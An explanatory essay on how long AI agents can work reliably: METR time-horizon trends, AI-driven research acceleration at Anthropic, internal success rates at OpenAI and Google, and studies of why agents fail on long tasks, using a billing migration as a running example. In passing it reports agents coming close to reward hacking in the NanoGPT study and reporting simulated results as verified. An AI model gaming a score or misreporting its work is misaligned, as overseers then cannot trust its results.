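*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Until recently, reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it many times without greatly increasing total training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The essay expected the doubling time to then return to seven months. Spending also limits growth, because continuing to scale compute would cost trillions of dollars after 2030.

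Another possibility is that developers have lengthened horizons by letting models do more computation on each task, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Fogelson and colleagues cite Ord's finding that extra computation brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks. If extra computation was the main source of recent gains, growth should slow.

OpenAI's data point the other way. In November 2026 the company published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text after their initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi observes that perplexity hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Perplexity has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. If the later stages keep improving too, OpenAI now has two sources of progress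 instead of one. Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on little text.

Very long tasks might also be easier than their length suggests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that a month-long software project, unlike an hour of debugging, has parts that different people can build separately. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, an agent's horizon could rise very quickly once it passed a few weeks, and would also become a less meaningful measure.

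The most important reason to expect faster growth is that AI may speed up its own development. Better agents help researchers build the next models sooner, and those models help even more.

### METR's study of Anthropic

To look for this effect inside a leading developer, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and published the results on 5 November 2026. They saw training compute data, staff surveys and internal test scores, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

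Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the passages quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

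METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document on its Haiku 5.5 model because METR includes newer models that the public can't use. From public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers estimate about 80% of the acceleration could come from the use of AI in research and development. That share is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly assists researchers and still contributes less through fully autonomous work. In informal polls, some of them estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's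 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts include the detailed description of the data and the analysis of what might hold progress back. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and where its findings relied on the removed material. METR also says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not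 have settled the matter. Critics quoted by Mother Jones object more generally that METR depends on the company's cooperation for its access.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the calculation. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could increase the acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its current view.

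These results do not translate directly into a doubling time. If the logarithm of the horizon rose linearly with the index, then after October 2025 the doubling time would have fallen from 131 days to about 70. METR's November update did not find a doubling time that short. Both studies could still be right, because the update covered only public models and a trend line responds slowly to a recent change. The public trend is the better basis for a firm's planning, since a firm can use only the agents it can buy. The Anthropic study is a reason not to treat a doubling time of 3.6 months as the fastest plausible case.

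### How earlier forecasts fared

METR's original trend, in which task length doubled every seven months, was too slow. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, it would have given about 3.3 hours a year later. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the projection.

Cotra used the same trend more cautiously on 14 January 2026. The best horizon was then about five hours, and at the long-run pace it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. About five weeks later, METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This was still below her median, but it meant that more than half the doublings needed to get from five hours to 24 had happened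 in a small fraction of the forecast period. The model had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026 if anyone could measure it. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would reach about 96 hours by the end of December, close to her revised guess.

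*METR Time Horizons* was no more accurate about AI's effect on research. It guessed that agents would double the pace of research at AI companies once their horizons reached about six months, which the trend put in early 2028. METR found roughly that acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, when measured horizons were far shorter. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. The expected return to seven-month doublings of the horizon had also not happened by November.

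Some forecasts predicted faster growth than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, included a curve that grew faster than an exponential. A commenter on tdo's page read it as implying an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and argued that GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached only 27 minutes in November, about a ninth of the four hours. However, thezvi judges that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, so *AI 2027* overestimated how soon AI would do long tasks reliably but underestimated how soon it would accelerate research.

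Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind fail for a more basic reason, which is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real ones. He says the length of task that agents could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest.

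## Checking the trend against real work

A benchmark horizon is a forecast, so a firm can check it against results. The firm would list jobs that people have handed to agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and compare the share that an agent finished acceptably without help with the benchmark curve. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 should succeed at about 76% of tasks in the middle of the two-to-four-hour range, measured in human time, and about 65% in the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range.

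The research group Epoch AI once asked why people still write their own emails if AIs can do most hour-long tasks. One of its answers was that a horizon applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. A fair test of METR's figures should therefore use software and research work, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released data on such work by their own staff.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

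OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Both October rates are about 30 points below what would be expected of a model with a 12-hour horizon, even though OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger models.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

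| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

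Some of these are broad categories and others are single tasks. The rates also don't account for task length, so some kinds of work may look easy only because the tasks are short.

OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, published in September and covering January to July. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

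Excluding uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, because they tend to do worst on work without a clear result, as METR found with its judgment tasks. Some apparent successes may also be failures. TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct, and a classifier could miss these.

The change since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rates exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it, but understate it if they began delegating harder tasks.

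The figures are also a poor measure of what agents can do with some help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and the 35% counts only unaided successes, then agents with occasional help completed more than 70% of these tasks. This would explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" able to handle some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that works under human direction.

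### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* converts the two companies' data into 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Extending that pattern to the newest models gives horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by a factor of more than 100.

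Google released data for only one period, so there is no trend to compare. Its other evidence is consistent with agents doing a lot of work but seldom finishing it alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research end to end. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another Russian news article, the company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists for this assessment. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but in September people delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents, up from 7.5% in April. About 88% of changes still needed human edits.

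### How much of the gap is real

Part of Naam's gap comes from extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's October models were several months newer than Mythos Preview, so the real factor is probably higher, but any higher figure depends on a benchmark result that nobody has measured.

Differences in how human task times were measured could explain much of the rest. METR timed people who were new to a project, and its own staff were 5 to 18 times faster on code they knew. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, adjusting for this would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that the difference in timing could be as much as tenfold but argues that the gap is too large for this alone to explain. OpenAI says only that it estimated the time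 "a human" would take, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of this adjustment applies.

The estimates may be poor. In a study of programmers who speed up the training of a small language model, METR (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how long their contributions had taken. Its total was about 37% below the programmers' total. It estimated around seven hours for one contribution that the programmer said took 40, most likely because the finished code showed little of the reading and failed experiments behind it. If OpenAI's classifier made similar errors, the tasks were longer than their labels and the agents did better than they seemed to.

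Ambiguous requests matter less. A METR-style curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives an unadjusted 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an unadjusted 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck, since 16 minutes is far outside both ranges. If 10% of the requests were impossible to complete as written, leaving them out raises the 80% horizon to about 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it rises to 44 minutes, still far short of nine hours.

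Choosing 80% changes the trend more than it changes the gap. Marcus has a point that 50% is a low bar, and a firm that can't check every result needs a higher one. But an 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the curve, which is hard to estimate from only two ranges of task length. The next table applies METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, first with a separate slope for each month and then with the slope held at 0.8.

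| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, slope of 0.8 | 34 minutes | 2 hours 27 minutes | 3.3 months |
| 80% horizon, slope of 0.8 | 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 3.3 months |

The 80% horizon hardly grows with separate slopes, much as Naam says, but grows as fast as METR's public trend with a fixed slope. Naam had monthly figures for more task lengths, which should give a better estimate of the slope. Even so, his claim that real-world progress is slow is less certain than his claim that there is a large gap.

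The gap between the benchmark and real work remains at a 50% success rate. The benchmark horizon was 12 hours in February. Doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 56 hours in October, or 25 times the 2.2-hour horizon on real work at OpenAI. If both horizons keep doubling at that pace, real work trails the benchmark by about a year and a half.

An eight-hour job has about a 30% chance of success on OpenAI's October curve, while the billing migration has a 58% chance on METR's. The lower figure is close to the 28% forecast if a newcomer would need 40 hours. For work full of local detail, around 30% is the more prudent forecast.

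### Long projects made of small parts

Some projects are far longer than any of these tasks but should still suit agents. For example, a team of agents could formalize a 1,000-page mathematical proof, which means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer program check every step.

If one person formalized a page every working day, the job would take about four years. If the whole job were treated as a single task, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have about a 0.5% chance of completing it, based on METR's curve.

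The real prospects should be much better. The checking program rejects an invalid step at once, so a mistake can't spread unnoticed through later work. If mathematicians have already published the proof, most of what the agents need to know is in print. A large proof also divides into smaller results, each with an exact statement, so one agent can rely on another's result without knowing its proof. People would still have to check that the definitions and the final theorem mean what they should, because the program can't, but these are a tiny part of the text.

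Success at such a project wouldn't mean that any single agent had a horizon of years, because much of the work would resemble METR's thousand separate mathematics problems. People might also steer the project, whereas OpenAI's figures are for work without help. Still, agents could in principle complete a very long project if its parts are small and a program can check each one.

### When the score is clear but the problem is hard

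An exact score doesn't guarantee success on a long task. METR tested this in July 2026 with a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the work behind each step, METR concluded that a further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. If A(x) is the percentage speed-up an agent finds with x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the budget x at which

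A(x) = x / 2,500

METR gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments. The models started from the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR re-ran their solutions, because the agents had mistaken random variation for improvement. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came second, with a speed-up of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

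At METR's wage, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, so the best agent was worth using for a job that would take a person nearly three working days. It wasn't worth using for much longer jobs, because it ran out of improvements as spending rose. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes the fruit within its reach and can't get the rest. Running it a second time adds little because the easy improvements have already been made.

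The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but called most of them "fiddling with knobs". Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest were close to reward hacking, such as stopping the training as soon as the model happened to reach the target.

The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% speed-up costs a person $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's harness was also wasteful, and experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, but METR doubts that a cheaper harness would have raised the largest speed-up by much. The study covers only agents working alone, and a person who uses an agent well might do better than either would alone.

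Newer models may already have changed the result, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists results from 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest, in which lower scores are better. Opus 4.8 scored 3,180 after a day and 3,018 by the end of a three-day run. The newer Claude Fable 5 scored 3,010 after a day and kept improving for longer, reaching 2,726 by the end of a run of almost nine days.

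### When people have to judge the result

Agents do worse when an expert has to judge the quality of their work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test built on two unpublished papers on AI. The researchers gave agents the papers' main questions, thousands of dollars of credit and six days. The people who had written the original papers then reviewed and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of poor or artificial data. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach.

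The agents had also used AI tools to review their drafts. These reviews included many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same unpromising directions.

An AI reviewer can therefore detect real weaknesses, but it might also rate an agent's output above better human work. This is a reason to treat OpenAI's success rates with caution, since they come from an AI classifier, and for a firm to have its own engineers do the grading.

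### When a benchmark horizon carries over

Lee observes that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while tasks at work are often tied to other tasks and other people. Sometimes it is unclear at the start what needs doing, or people disagree at the end about whether it was done well. A benchmark horizon is most likely to hold for jobs without these complications.

A reliable check helps most when it covers each part of the work as well as the final result, as it would in formalizing a proof, but it isn't enough by itself. Programs can test inference code, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at writing it only 25% of the time. A likely reason is that the code has to fit a large private system that an outsider wouldn't know. The NanoGPT contest had an exact score and little hidden context, but the agents still ran out of ideas because other people had already found the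 easy improvements. The horizon should therefore carry over best to work that uses known methods, has the necessary facts written down, and can be checked along the way.

The billing migration meets some of these conditions. The methods are standard, and a program can compare the totals in the two databases. But the change in what negative amounts mean isn't written down. If the agent misreads them the same way in both databases, the totals will agree and still be wrong. Writing down such conventions before the run would make the job more like a benchmark task and the 58% forecast more accurate.

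The firm could learn more by giving the agent about 20 different jobs that its engineers have already finished, each of which took them around eight hours. The agent should get the engineers' original instructions but have no access to their solutions. Engineers should grade the results by the standard they apply to live systems, record any help separately, and count unclear outcomes instead of dropping them. At a success rate of 58%, the agent would complete about 12 of the 20 jobs, and at 30% about six, so a trial of this size would usually show which forecast is nearer.

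## Finding out why agents fail on long tasks

The firm would learn from a trial of this kind how often its agent fails, but not why. The reason matters for choosing a limit, because shorter tasks should make an agent more reliable if it becomes more error-prone the longer it works. But if it makes most of its serious mistakes at the start of a task, shorter tasks could make it less reliable, since dividing the same work into more tasks means more starts.

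### Small errors over many steps

The simplest explanation is that errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, which is also the assumption behind the argument for exponential growth. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Its chance of completing 100 steps is therefore about 37% if it is 99% accurate on each step, and about 90% if it is 99.9% accurate.

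With the same small gain in per-step accuracy, the length of task an agent can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that tests of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is.

If the billing migration takes 300 steps, an agent with a 58% chance of success makes a fatal error about once every 550 steps. For a 99% chance, it could make one only about once every 30,000 steps.

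The formula doesn't account for the errors that agents repair, or for the further errors that unrepaired ones can lead to.

### Errors that agents repair

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps, though one repair took 78. In one run, an agent looking up flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake one step later and soon reopened the airline's site.

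If an agent makes errors at a rate of ε per step and repairs a share r of them, only the unrepaired errors can ruin the task, and the chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε(1 − r))^n. With a 1% error rate, repairing half the errors raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 61%.

Newer models seem to be better at repairing their errors. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. In the formula, that improvement would make the reachable task 1.6 times as long even if the newer model made just as many errors.

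Fixing only some of the errors did not help much. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18% when they fixed some, and 21% when they fixed none. Easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to fix, so the fixes don't fully explain the 60%. Still, a single unfixed error often seems to be enough to make an agent fail a task.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found less recovery in 2,518 runs on programming, terminal and biology tasks. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. This test of recovery is stricter than the one Duan and colleagues used, because the whole task has to succeed.

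Recovery from mistakes depended heavily on feedback. Agents fixing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed them. Agents working in a terminal noticed their mistakes more often but, without such feedback, did not recover. In the migration, a badly formatted date would probably make the new database reject a record, and the agent could correct it, but a refund recorded as a charge would produce no error message.

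### Errors that lead to more errors

Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This doesn't show that the first error caused the second, since an agent working on a task that is too hard for it will make many errors in a row anyway. Separating the two explanations requires planting errors and checking whether more errors follow.

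Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

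Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the p^n formula assumes it stays constant. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further with more errors in the history, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns largely by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

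Larger models stayed more accurate as tasks got longer, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct. But they were still more likely to make mistakes when the history contained their own errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect on questions that models had often answered correctly at first. Accuracy fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer in the conversation and by 24–62% after five, and more than three quarters of the new wrong answers repeated an earlier one.

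Results were different for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 with at least 80% accuracy, whereas even large models could not reliably add more than about six without reasoning.

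Today's leading agents are reasoning models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for the models of 2024. But in this test a wrong answer affected only the text in the model's context. An agent's mistakes can also change files and databases, and those changes remain whether or not they appear in the context.

For that reason, hiding mistakes from an agent can make its later work worse. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents at 319 points where the agent had stored a wrong value. They edited the record of the run and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The model got 66% of the remaining items right when the researchers added a note describing the error, compared with 51% when they added an equally long note with no useful content. Rewriting the record to show that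 the agent had stored the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

So in the migration, a harness shouldn't simply delete failed attempts from the agent's history. If the agent has already written wrong amounts to the new table, deleting the record of that step leaves them there and removes the best reason to check them.

### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

Survival analysis describes these patterns with a hazard. An agent's hazard of failure is its chance of making a mistake it can't recover from in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't already made one. The hazard is constant in the p^n formula. It would rise with self-conditioning and fall if the hardest decisions came first.

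In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord proposed that the hazard is constant for each minute of human time. The chance of success is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. For the migration this gives 2^(−8/12), or 63%, and every hour of the job carries the same 5.6% risk. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the good fit to METR's data as a sign that long tasks are chains of smaller ones and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

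People did not fit this pattern. About half of METR's contractors succeeded at 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours. The actual rate was above 20%.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the agents too, because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The next table compares the two curves with METR's for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

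| Length of task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (slope 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 89% | 79% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |

The choice of curve makes little difference for the migration but a large one for much shorter or longer tasks. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but not by enough to show which is right. Ord slightly favours Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible on general grounds.

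A falling hazard across many tasks doesn't show that the risk falls within any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. If we compare tasks lasting one hour, two hours, three hours and so on, the average hazard appears to drop from 10.5% in the first hour to 3.9% in the ninth, even though the risk within each task stays constant. This happens because the agent has already failed at most of the hard tasks by the ninth hour, so most of the surviving runs are on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

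Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve like METR's can't rule out a rising hazard within tasks, however precisely anyone measures the curve. The fit of Hamilton's curve therefore can't establish that the hazard falls.

Zhao instead compares METR's repeated runs of each agent on the same task. Two runs of one task have the same difficulty, so comparing them helps separate differences between tasks from changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within a task, the chance that two runs of an eight-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult 16-hour task succeeds, which is 44% on the firm's curve. If the hazard falls during a task, the second half of the 16-hour task is safer than the first, so a task with the same chance of success as the two short runs combined must be longer than 16 hours. If the hazard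 rises, that task must be shorter.

In METR's data it tends to be shorter. For the strongest models in the revised task collection, the median estimate was about 1.4 times the original length, where a constant hazard would give 2. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five of the strongest models in the older collection, the 95% intervals indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The newer data were less consistent. When Zhao again compared only runs from different batches, three of the five strong models with enough data showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of ten models did.

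These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data. The runs must be independent apart from the difficulty they share, because a server fault that spoiled several runs at once would look like a rising hazard. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length. Most importantly, an eight-hour task must behave like the first eight hours of a longer one. Otherwise, the results might only mean that the difficulty of tasks for an AI grows faster than the time they take a person. Zhao's analysis is a good reason to reject the claim that METR's data show a falling hazard, but it is weaker evidence that the hazard rises.

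### Where failed runs go wrong

Logs of failed runs give more direct evidence of when fatal mistakes occur. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs by programming agents in a terminal, about two thirds of which failed. In the typical failed run, the agent made the decisive error at step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16.

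That is early for runs that averaged about 35 steps. If fatal errors occurred at a steady rate, the typical one would come at about step 13, by a rough calculation. Failures therefore seem to cluster near the start, as they would if the hazard fell during a run. But runs on the hardest tasks also fail soonest, so differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. So could the way failures are traced, because people looking for the source of a failure tend to settle on an early step.

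Many of these early faults are bad plans or wrong beliefs. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid actions, such as malformed commands, were the most common mistakes but mostly followed from earlier ones, and that failures usually started with errors in reasoning or planning. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault was a wrong decision in 42% and a made-up fact or result in 26%. In another 11%, the agent misread or ignored something it had been shown.

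In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it had found as verified. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief.

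Wang and colleagues also had an AI model judge from the logs which remedies could have caught each failure, but did not re-run the agents with the remedies in place. An independent reviewer who read the evidence the agent had ignored might have caught 74% of the failures. Setting the goal and the agent's permissions in writing at the start might have caught 67%, and checking the agent's beliefs against the files or websites might have caught 43%. The model judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

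Some failures had little to do with the agent. In one set of 58 runs that Wang and colleagues scanned, 26 crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A longer run makes more requests, so it is more likely to hit a fault like this, even if the agent works as well in the last hour as in the first.

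### Memory and context

Long tasks also require an agent to remember more. Chen and colleagues distinguish the amount of text a model can read at once from the memory of the whole system. A harness can carry a long job through a short context by summarising the earlier work, but anything missing from the summary is lost unless it was saved elsewhere. If the firm's agent reads at the start that negative amounts changed meaning in 2019, but the summary includes only a note that the old records were reviewed, the agent may convert the later tables wrongly.

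In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured several parts of memory separately. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time without reasoning first. For each record, it had to add two numbers, increase a counter by one and say whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs, the model never got the counter wrong, and its errors on the sums stayed fairly steady. But its hazard of misjudging whether a code was new rose from about 0.2% per record in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

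The hazard rose because the later steps required more memory. Late in the run, the model was no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 records earlier. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, which could only occur late in the run, and from new codes that the model wrongly identified as repeats.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, while the sums were barely affected. In another test, Serval added ten to the counter in the model's history, and the model carried on from the wrong number in every run. Repeating the correct number before each record fixed this within two records. These results may not carry over to today's much stronger models, but they suggest that agents should keep important facts in a short, accurate note, separate from the growing history of the run.

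Memory can also do harm by preserving errors. In 74 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent kept the original error and reused it later. A perfect memory would not have helped in those cases unless the agent had also questioned what it remembered.

### Reliability per hour of work

Each explanation for failure implies something different about short tasks. Suppose the agent has a 58% chance of completing the migration in one run, and the firm could split the job into two independent four-hour parts. The next table shows the chance that both parts succeed if each starts with the hazard of a fresh task and nobody checks or corrects the first.

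| Hazard within a task | One eight-hour run | Two four-hour parts |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 58% | 49% |
| Constant | 58% | 58% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 58% | 76% |

If the hazard is constant, an hour of work is equally risky in a short task or a long one, though short tasks can still waste less work because a failure in one needn't spoil another. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, short tasks are less reliable per hour, because each one begins with the period when failure is most likely. If the hazard rises, as it does when k is 2, short tasks are more reliable per hour. Zhao's median estimate of k for the strongest models in the newer data is close to 2.

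The 76% is probably too high for the migration. Starting a new run clears a cluttered context, but it doesn't correct wrong amounts already in the database. If the first part misreads the negative amounts and the second part uses its output, the second part starts with the same error, however short it is. The firm would gain more from having someone who knows the billing records check how the agent interprets them before it converts anything.

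## Identifying the risks that grow with task length

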